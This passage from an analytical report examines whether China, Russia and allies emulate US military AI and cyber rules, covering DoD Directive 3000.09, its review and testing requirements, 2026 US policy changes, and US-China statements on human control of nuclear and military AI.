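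These criticisms contain no sign that either government wanted to adopt the doctrine. Both had been preparing for such operations before it existed. FireEye records that a Chinese military text from 2013 already described elite network warfare forces, and that Russia attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015. Volt Typhoon may have started before or after the Pentagon's announcement, since "at least five years" of access shows only that it had begun by early 2019.

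China and Russia also haven't relied much on the doctrine to excuse what they do. Chinese agencies publicly claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal group and that the Americans had invented its link to the state, so they had no need to justify its intrusions. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, which the Americans there understood as a warning about Taiwan. If that is right, China was preparing for a possible war, and its motive had little to do with American cyber doctrine.

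Allies have been more willing to follow. In its 2022 security strategy, Japan set a goal of matching or surpassing the cyber capabilities of leading Western countries, and a 2025 law lets its authorities enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. Japan had long restricted such operations. This change is better evidence of emulation than anything known about China or Russia, although Japan works closely with American forces and could have learned the approach from them directly.

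### The spread of cyber commands

Military hacking organizations have spread among both allies and rivals. The United States set up Cyber Command in 2009 and 2010, and dozens of countries have since created similar organizations, including Germany in 2017 and Britain in 2020. Russia's defense minister announced in 2017 that the country had information operations troops.

China put its military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015. The force also handled space and electronic warfare, so it was not simply a copy of US Cyber Command. In April 2024 China replaced the force and gave cyber operations a separate one, an arrangement closer to the American one. Recorded Future expects the change to make Chinese operations more effective, but does not attribute it to American influence. Any large army that depends on computers has reason to put its hackers under one command,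 whether or not a rival has done so.

Chinese writers paid attention to American hacking, but they may have learned more about it from leaks than from official publications. The *Global Times* article said Snowden had "upgraded our understanding of cyberspace" and that American cyberattacks were probably a sharper weapon than traditional military force. This fits competitive copying, since the newspaper was impressed by American power.

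The reorganization may nevertheless have made some Chinese hacking more disciplined. FireEye expected central control to reduce criminal and unauthorized use of the army's resources, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* suggested it might help explain the fall in intrusions. As with Soviet nuclear weapons, a government seeking firmer control over its own forces could reduce unauthorized operations without adopting a foreign rule.

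## Human judgment and testing rules for weapons

Directive 3000.09 is probably the easiest American rule on military AI for a rival to copy. It is public, it names the officials who must approve a weapon, and it lists what they must check. Some of its requirements would help any army that wants reliable weapons. Others take time or restrict the officers who want the weapon, so a rival would give something up by adopting them. In 2026 the United States ordered a rewrite of the directive and pushed for faster testing, so foreign readers now have two rather different American examples to follow.

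### What the directive asks of a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), says which weapons need extra review but does not ban any type. The national security site Lawfare notes that people inside and outside the Pentagon often mistake this requirement for a ban. The directive applies only to weapons and excludes mines and cyber tools.

The human-judgment requirement in the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* is mostly a rule about design and training. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that dates from the 2012 version. The controls must show a trained operator what the weapon is doing and provide clear steps for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions.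 If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. The limit on area was new in 2023, according to *Noteworthy*, an annotated copy of the directive by Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy air-defense radars in a valley within the next hour. Nobody has to approve the attack on each radar. The commander exercises judgment by choosing the valley, the hour and the type of target, and by knowing how the drone behaves. If the drone finds no radar within the hour, it has to stop or signal for instructions.

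The directive does not say how much the commander must know about who else is in the valley, or whether the hour could be a week. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up such ambiguities. But American diplomats had made the phrase the centerpiece of their position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and Scharre thought changing it would have been very significant. Because the phrase is ambiguous, a rival that adopted it would have committed itself to little. The limits on time and area and the rules about controls are more demanding, and outsiders could check some of them if they ever obtained the weapon.

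### Who has to approve it

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the developers have a plan for testing. Before the armed forces can field the weapon, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. By then the developers need test results, trained operators, a finished legal review and a way to monitor the weapon in use.

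Many weapons are exempt. The examples in the table apply the directive's rules to simple cases.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank the operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it | No | It defends a crewed ship, under supervision, against objects rather than people |
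| The same gun on an uncrewed boat, with a remote supervisor | No | The 2023 version removed the need for special approval |
| A drone that finds and attacks radars by itself | Yes | It selects targets and is not a supervised defense |
| The same drone, altered to attack tanks | Yes, again | Its targets differ substantially from those already approved |

The 2023 revision loosened some rules and tightened others. Under the 2012 version, a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from senior review only if people nearby could shut it down by hand when it malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the 2023 version drops this condition. But the new version also specifies when a modified weapon needs new approval, an addition Scharre calls particularly consequential. It also requires weapons programs to record why they think they are exempt, so they cannot avoid review simply by failing to ask whether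 they need it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that requires notification of these waivers. The directive does not provide for waivers of its testing rules.

It is unclear whether the review has ever changed a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. The outlet inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. In 2023 the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A Chinese officer can therefore read how the review should work but cannot find a published case in which it caught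 a fault or stopped a bad design. If rivals copy practices that visibly work, they have little reason to copy this review.

### The testing rules

The directive requires two kinds of checks. Verification and validation show whether engineers built the system as specified and whether it does what its users need. In testing and evaluation, testers then try the system out, first during development and later in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the system does that nobody designed it to do.

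Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, they must retest it to make sure the safety features still work, and any new operating state the change creates needs its own tests. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data. Someone must also keep watching for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that would make the old test results unreliable. For example, a drone that learned to recognize trucks in a desert may need new tests before it flies over snow.

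Unlike the American standard for nuclear accidents, the directive does not set a threshold that a weapon must meet. It calls only for "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks while the weapon still does its job, and specifies that this does not mean minimizing risk by never attacking. The 2012 version said that testing should "ensure" that weapons work as expected. The 2023 version says that testing should "provide sufficient confidence" that they do, which Scharre considers a softer requirement. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but does not state them.

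In the adoption model, the directive lowers a rival's learning costs only slightly. It gives a rival's defense ministry some guidance on how to organize reviews and what to test for, but it doesn't solve the harder problems of obtaining test data, finding emergent behavior, and deciding how many simulated missions are enough.

Most of the testing rules also serve the army that follows them. The directive counts jamming, decoys and hacking as causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. Any army wants its drones to keep working when an enemy jams them, so if China tests its drones against jamming, that is very weak evidence that it copied the United States. Better evidence would be a Chinese rule that used the more arbitrary American details, such as an exemption for defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", or a requirement that three officials approve a weapon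 before development and a slightly different three approve it before fielding.

### How other governments' principles compare

The 2023 directive also incorporates the five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The "reliable" principle requires that an AI system have well-defined uses and that its developers test it for those uses throughout its life. The "governable" principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The "equitable" principle requires only "deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias.

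Among allies, NATO adopted its own AI principles in 2021, and Britain published a defense AI strategy in 2022. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a Harvard study group, says that the British strategy and a framework India published in 2024 contain principles similar to the American ones. It says that China has not formalized any such principles. China's position paper on military AI for the United Nations, which the white paper dates to 2022, instead affirms more general aims, including safety and control in use, and says that national uses of AI should serve the shared interests of humanity.

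India is a useful case because it is neither an American ally nor a rival, so it does not have to make its rules compatible with American ones. But any similarity between their rules would not prove that India copied the American principles. The G20 countries, which include the United States, China, Russia, Britain and India, endorsed general AI principles in 2019, the year before the Pentagon adopted its own. The G20 principles already covered transparency, safety and accountability, so several governments could have adapted them for military use.

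Mishra and colleagues also warn against reading much into shared vocabulary. They expect the four governments to put words such as "responsibility" and "reliability" into practice quite differently, because their politics and international commitments differ. This fits Acharya's account of localization.

#### What the dates can show

China's UN papers on autonomous weapons, which begin in 2018, and Russia's 2022 concept for military AI all came after the original American directive, so both countries could have copied from it. But American diplomats had also been repeating the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" at UN talks that Chinese and Russian diplomats attended. If a Chinese paper contains a similar phrase, its drafters may have got it from a meeting or another country's proposal instead of from the directive. China also wrote these papers for foreign diplomats, so they are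 a poor guide to what the Chinese military tells its own engineers.

| Subject | American text | Chinese position, as Mishra and colleagues describe it | What it suggests about copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Control in use | A shared concern, but the UN talks could explain it |
| Safety | Testing within defined uses, for the system's whole life | Safety in use | Too general to trace |
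| Wider purpose | Obey the law of war and minimize unintended bias | Serve the shared interests of humanity | Different |
| Form | A directive that assigns tasks to named offices | A diplomatic paper, with no formal set of principles | No sign that China copied the procedure |

The last row is the most informative, and it is consistent with NSCAI's 2021 remark about published Chinese rules. So the evidence of adoption on paper consists of general aims that many governments share.

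#### Why definitions matter

A government can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up many weapons if it defines the banned category narrowly enough. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from the rest. If a ban covered only weapons that nobody can stop after launch, it would still allow a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, so an army could accept such a ban and still build most of what it wanted.

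The American definition is much broader and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The Pentagon would therefore treat the drone with the off switch as an autonomous weapon. A drone used for attack would need senior review, though reviewers might well approve it. A narrow ban is more restrictive than this review but covers fewer weapons, so a state that calls for one may sound stricter than the United States while restricting fewer of its own weapons.

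The American directive has the same problem, because it does not cover software that helps people choose targets but is not part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Pentagon should treat as a weapon system the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A rival that copied the current directive exactly could leave its targeting software without any senior review.

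### What outsiders can see of Chinese practice

Contract notices give some idea of what the Chinese military buys. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* describes a CSET study of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and defense research institutes were the main suppliers, but many less traditional companies also won contracts. The institute uses the study to show how quickly China can turn civilian technology into military equipment.

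To assess safety, it would be more useful to know how many of these contracts paid for testing. A notice for a test range, a standard evaluation dataset or an independent inspection would be evidence that the PLA was spending money on safeguards. That would be stronger evidence than a diplomatic paper, though it would not show where the idea came from. The growing number of suppliers could make testing more necessary, because a company that has always made civilian drones may know little about jamming or the law of war.

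Mishra and colleagues report that a team at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically. Nothing in their report suggests that the team was testing whether a weapon was safe. Simulation is a normal part of weapons testing, and Directive 3000.09 recommends it for checking software, but these simulations may be meant for planning or training.

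Equipment is easier to see than the rules for using and testing it. At a parade in Beijing on September 3, 2025, China displayed unmanned ground systems, including machines that the state-run China News Service called robotic wolves. The parade shows that the machines exist, but not whether they can choose their own targets, whether a soldier has to approve each shot, or what tests they passed before the army accepted them.

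There is no further public evidence of adoption in practice. In articles from 2020–2022 that Bresnick studied, Chinese engineers complained that China lacked standards for testing autonomous weapons, but the PLA may have written standards since then without publishing them. China may be testing seriously, but nothing public shows that American rules changed how China or Russia tests. Even for the United States, outsiders know much more about the rules than about the results, because the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews.

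### How the American rules changed in 2026

#### The January strategy

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy meant to make it an "AI-first" fighting force. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the strategy calls for a "wartime approach" to removing obstacles in areas including testing, certification and contracting. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by law and refer the others to senior leaders.

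Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a law. It is unclear whether the new board could waive the directive's testing rules, but the strategy gives officials a reason to treat a slow test as an obstacle to remove. The institute supports the push for speed but worries about this. It recommends that the board combine each waiver with continued evaluation and keep records, so that programs do not build up hidden problems that surface when the military most needs those programs.

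The Pentagon also changed what it expects from AI companies. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told it to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

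The dispute was partly about who should set the limits. A government can reasonably object to a supplier deciding how its army may fight, even if it wants similar limits itself. But a foreign official who followed the dispute would have seen the American government punish a company for insisting on a restriction, which sets a poor example of restraint regardless of what the directive says.

#### The June memorandum

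On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No clear public record shows that the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the version foreign readers can study.

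The memorandum still calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, "steerable" and "controllable". It asks for plans that include an AI test range. It also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, which the government may publish "where appropriate". If published in detail, these methods could be more useful to foreign engineers than the directive, because they would explain how to test as well as telling people to do it.

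But the memorandum stresses the chain of command for American forces and never uses the phrase "human judgment". It mentions "appropriate human oversight" only to accuse America's competitors of having little regard for it. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes, in an introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz, that the memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

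Chinese texts already emphasize control, and the PLA has its own reasons to insist on obedience to commanders. If the new American directive places more emphasis on control and the chain of command, the two countries' rules may look more alike even if China has changed nothing. A researcher who compared only the latest versions could easily mistake the American change for Chinese copying.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the "compressed" schedule, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. He also warned that foreign adversaries might cause accidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry, because an accident could lead a host country to restrict American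 access to its bases or airspace.

Rivals might exploit the pause for human judgment, but Gallego's warning implies that they could also exploit poorly tested American weapons. The pause may be the greater weakness in a missile defense that has only seconds to react, while poor testing is probably the greater weakness in a drone operating near allied civilians.

#### The test office

The directive relies heavily on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which is separate from the services that buy the weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for the largest programs, and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

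Adoption capacity theory predicts that a rival will be slow to accept independent reviewers. The proposed cut suggests that such reviewers are also vulnerable in the United States, which published the rule. If Congress approves the cut, the office will have to check a growing number of autonomous weapons with much less money. The United States could then do less of the testing the directive describes, even if the directive itself does not change.

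### What Congress might write into law

While the Pentagon was pushing for speed, some members of Congress tried to make the rules harder to change. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would turn the directive's review process and human-judgment requirement into law. According to Liang, the text sets detailed limits on autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

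| Subject | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels", without a definition | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping the weapon | Clear procedures for deactivating it | Supervision, a way to intervene or stop it, and a fail-safe for manual control |
| Records | Technology that the relevant personnel can audit | Records of the data and logic used to select targets |
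| Accidents | Monitoring for changes that could cause failures | A central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | A ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate one |
| Legal force | Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite | Law, if Congress passes it |

The Senate version would give a rival much more to copy. A foreign engineer can do little with the phrase "appropriate levels", but could build a system that records why it chose each target. The accident reports could be even more useful if the Pentagon published some of them, because evidence from China suggests that its military writers pay attention to American failures. An obvious reason not to publish them is that an enemy would also learn from them how to make the weapons fail.

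The nuclear clause resembles the public statement that NSCAI wanted, but it would be stronger because a president can withdraw a statement alone but needs a vote in Congress to repeal a law. The clause would still allow AI in nuclear planning. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee did not include that ban.

None of this binds the Pentagon unless Congress passes it. On June 5, the House Armed Services Committee approved a sparser version, which would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues but would leave more decisions to the department. Liang wrote that the Senate language faced an uncertain path. The outcome matters for the claim about publication because a rival would have more reason to believe in American restraint if it were law than if the next defense secretary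 could remove it.

### A new command for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon also plans to put its scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, and a November 30 memo set the schedule, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command ready for initial operations by October 1. The new command requires legislation, though the memo says the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time. The Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June.

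The memo describes the command's mission as quickly building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons. The mission statement does not mention testing or human judgment, although Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons. A single headquarters might make safety easier, because it could give every operator the same training and alert all units to a software fault at once. But it might also become a powerful advocate for getting weapons into service sooner.

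If China or Russia creates a similar command in the next few years, it will be hard to say why, because any large army with thousands of drones has practical reasons to manage them together, as with cyber commands. A rival could also copy the command and its production targets but ignore the review process, much as the Chinese drafters of 2017 may have borrowed from American AI plans without including a rule for weapons.

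### Whether rivals have noticed

Russian media have reported on at least one of the changes. In June 2026 the Pentagon revised its internal guidance on selecting targets, and journalists obtained a copy. On June 26 the Russian state news agency Sputnik published a Chinese-language article about it, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* ("Media: Pentagon Allows AI a Greater Role in Future Military Target Selection", 2026). Sputnik reported that people initiate actions under the current rules, but that the new guidance discusses a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. It also said that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI might require the American military to use fully autonomous systems.

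The Russian news site Life.ru, which receives money from Russia's digital ministry, covered the same story that day and credited the American news agency Bloomberg. Its headline said that the Pentagon would trust AI to choose targets in future wars.

These articles show that Russian journalists noticed the change and that Sputnik reported it to Chinese readers, but not that Russian or Chinese officials used it to write a rule or defend a weapon. Both articles rely on a leaked document rather than a published one. As with American hacking, foreign audiences may learn at least as much from leaks as from what the United States chooses to publish.

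There is no public evidence that Chinese or Russian officials have cited the January strategy, the proposed cut to the test office or the Senate text as a reason to change their own rules. It may be too early, since most of these changes are less than a year old and military regulations often take longer to write. A Chinese officer who wanted to skip a test could also point to the American strategy in a private meeting, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

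The clearest reference to a rival's rules in these documents is in the American memorandum from June, which cites competitors' supposed disregard for human oversight as a reason the United States must move faster. If Sputnik's summary is right, the targeting guidance gives adversaries' progress as a possible reason for full autonomy. This is the assurance game from NSCAI's nuclear proposal, except that fear leads each government to loosen its rules because it believes the other has none. The memorandum also orders American intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including governance and policies that threaten the United States. They may therefore learn whether China has adopted stricter testing long before the public does.

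## Declarations and agreements between rivals

In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China jointly affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had published a similar rule two years earlier and had openly asked China to match it. The joint statement looks like the best success in military AI for advocates of publishing safety rules, but it doesn't show that China copied the American rule. The two presidents reached the statement in a meeting, and governments can agree on the same words without either copying the other.

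### How one government's rule becomes a joint statement

A joint statement often starts as one government's rule. That government's diplomats offer the text to other governments, which ask to cut or soften a phrase or add a sentence. If the governments agree on a text, each may publish its own account of it, and the accounts can differ.

In a bargain, each side gets something in return, such as a matching promise, a trade concession, or a summit that looks productive to its public. A government that emulates a rival needs nothing in return, because it wants the practice for its own reasons and will adopt it even if the rival drops it. A signer may also have held the position already, in which case signing requires little of it and changes nothing. To judge a joint statement, we therefore need to know what each government had said and done before, and what it received for signing.

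A government can copy a coded lock or a testing rule by itself, but some safety measures, such as a hotline, require an agreement with the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and opened it that August. The Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television recalled this history in October 2026 in *中美AI “拐点”？* ("A Turning Point for China-US AI?", 2026), which covered a new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents.

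### Human control of nuclear launch

NSCAI's hope that an American pledge of human control over nuclear launch would lead competitors to make their own was tested in 2022. That June, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it used AI. In a joint paper that July for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated the promise for American forces that October.

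The three allies described this as long-standing policy, so they were announcing no change in how they ran their own arsenals. They wanted other countries to make the same statement, and in May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department publicly urged China and Russia to do so.

#### What China had said before

China had already called in its papers for the UN for human control of AI weapons in general, but had not made a separate public promise about nuclear launch. In October 2023 Xi Jinping had also published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and for countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI.

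China had little to give up by accepting the American rule. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Communist Party keeps tight control of the armed forces. A machine that could launch missiles by itself would threaten both the promise and the party's authority.

GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that China had resisted a public declaration on AI and nuclear launch, and describes months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind. In September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China declined to endorse a document that included the allies' nuclear language. A month later, the Biden administration issued a national security memo that prohibited using AI to bypass existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

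#### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed that countries should develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. Chinese state television described both points in nearly the same terms two years later, so the governments do not seem to disagree about what their leaders said.

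The nuclear sentence in the Lima statement is narrower than the one the allies published in 2022, which also covers actions that *inform* a decision. If an AI system read satellite data and warned a president that missiles were on their way, the 2022 promise would require human involvement in producing that warning. The Lima statement would require only that a person make the decision, even if that person had ten minutes and no way to check the system. Early warning is one of the uses that worried the Chinese defense writers in Bresnick's study, but the sentence their government accepted does not cover it.

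The sentence on military AI may have a different origin. The phrase "prudent and responsible" appears in Xi's 2023 initiative, and the Chinese wording is almost the same. The phrase is too common to prove its origin, but the Americans are at least as likely to have accepted a Chinese sentence as the Chinese are to have accepted an American one. If the Americans did accept a Chinese sentence, each government got one of its own published positions into the text, as one would expect in a bargain.

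Neither side claimed that the agreement had stopped anything. *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (The Star, 2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He called human control "a good place to start". The agreement is hard to count as adoption in practice because, by Sullivan's account, there was no dangerous practice to change.

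The statement by Biden and Xi is better evidence of adoption on paper. Without the 2022 statements and two years of American requests, the two presidents might well have discussed something else. Publication probably helped put the subject on the agenda and supplied some of the wording, but it had not been enough in the previous two years. China refused similar language in Seoul, where dozens of governments were involved, then accepted a narrower version in a statement with the United States alone. It may have objected to other parts of the Seoul document, or valued a statement that treated it as America's equal. The meeting was also expected to be Biden's last with Xi, so both men may have wanted it to produce an agreement.

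#### Russia

Russia is not known to have made a pledge like the one in Lima, though it sometimes joins other nuclear powers in statements of principle. In January 2022, seven weeks before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it affirmed with the United States, China, Britain and France that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. That statement did not mention AI, and the invasion left few occasions for another joint statement.

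Russia's silence does not necessarily mean that it wants machines to launch its missiles. The Soviet Union built a system, usually called Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, the designers considered making it fully automatic but left the final step to duty officers in a protected bunker. If it still works that way, Russia could sign the Lima sentence without changing the system, though the broader language of 2022 might raise awkward questions about the sensors that activate it.

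NSCAI's proposal had mixed results. One of the two rivals made a similar pledge after two years, in return for a matching American one, and the other has made no such pledge.

### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing first agreed to official talks on AI in 2023 and met in Geneva in May 2024. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the purpose in loftier terms, speaking of human civilization and the common welfare.

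American experts immediately began arguing about what the United States would have to concede for talks on AI safety. Some thought it would have to loosen its controls on selling advanced chips to China, while others wanted to keep or tighten them. Published rules don't cause this dispute, because a foreign reader can read them without giving anything up.

#### The September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue, evidently meaning the first since talks restarted under Trump. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next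 exchange in November. Their militaries also agreed to conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing and handling crises.

Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's global president, told Chinese state television that he understood the incident channel was already running. Its value will depend on details missing from the Chinese list, such as what counts as an incident and whether either side has to report one. If the governments used it to describe their own failures, it might spread safety practices better than a declaration would, since a rival told only of an accident may not learn its cause.

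The same Chinese program relayed a CNN report of one such accident, in which American forces had begun preparing to board a merchant ship after an AI-assisted intelligence report misidentified its cargo. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it. The program then turned to the Pentagon's January strategy for an "AI-first" force, so viewers saw an example of why human review matters, followed by evidence that the Americans were speeding up.

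In the White House talks, Xi said that people must keep control of AI technology and that China and the United States should jointly prevent its misuse, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* ("Xi Jinping Holds Talks with US President Trump", 2026). Xinhua also quotes Trump as favoring dialogue and cooperation on AI. But Roytburg describes Trump as rejecting guardrails in public while American officials discussed them in private.

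#### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, which he called very important. Neither government included this agreement in any written statement it released afterward.

China's account comes closest. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It presents this as something Xi said, not as something both leaders agreed, and the sentence does not mention the military. A longer Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump", 2026), adds only that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and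 "superintelligence". (In September Trump had ordered the US government to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence".)

Xi had used the same Chinese words for keeping AI under human control in his 2023 initiative, so they are not a sign that China had recently borrowed anything from the Pentagon.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes these versions from the same interview:

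| Bessent's wording | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes" | A person taking part each time a ship's automatic gun fires at a missile |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | Human involvement in large attacks, with small ones left open |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human involved | A person who gives the order to begin |

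Read literally, the first version is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets some weapons choose their own targets. Every large army already meets the last version, since generals do not let software decide to start a campaign. A drone that picked out and attacked a truck on its own would break the first version but not the last. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

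Bessent's statement is a finance minister's remark about military policy, and a Chinese officer could not find it in any Chinese text, though it may accurately report something Trump and Xi said to each other. Obama and Xi announced the 2015 promise on commercial hacking together, and the two countries still disagreed later over whether China had kept it.

It is also unclear what, if anything, either side conceded. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. The United States did not relax its chip controls for the meeting, and the Commerce Department had tightened them three days earlier. But the leaders also discussed tariffs, drugs and Taiwan, so a concession on one subject could have been traded for a statement on another. If neither side conceded anything, the most likely reason is that neither had promised to do anything new.

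### Declarations that anyone can join

An open declaration differs from a summit in that one government, or a few, writes the text and invites everyone else to endorse it. The signers do not bargain with each other over concessions, so a rival's endorsement would be closer to emulation. The drafters can still cut parts of the text to attract more signers.

The United States launched its Political Declaration in February 2023 with the allies' sentence on nuclear weapons and the Pentagon's best-known phrase, a call for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both were gone by November, when the State Department announced 47 endorsers. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* lists the ten measures that remained. Under these measures, people who handle military AI should exercise "appropriate care" and have enough training to resist automation bias, the tendency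 to trust a machine's answer too readily.

The declaration keeps other parts of the American approach, in terms close to the Pentagon's own rules. Signers agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, that testing should continue throughout a system's life, and that signers should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. For systems that keep learning after they enter service, signers should check that safety features still work. But none of these measures specifies which officials must approve a weapon or how many tests are enough, and the declaration has no legal force.

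The last well-publicized count, in November 2024, was roughly 58 endorsers. Forty-seven had joined in the first nine months, and 11 more joined over the following year. If the norm were approaching a cascade, it should have been gaining supporters faster over time.

#### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding text.

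| Text | Date | United States | China | Russia | Governments in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited | About 60 |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 47, later about 58 |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse | About 60 |
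| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse | 35 of 85 attending |

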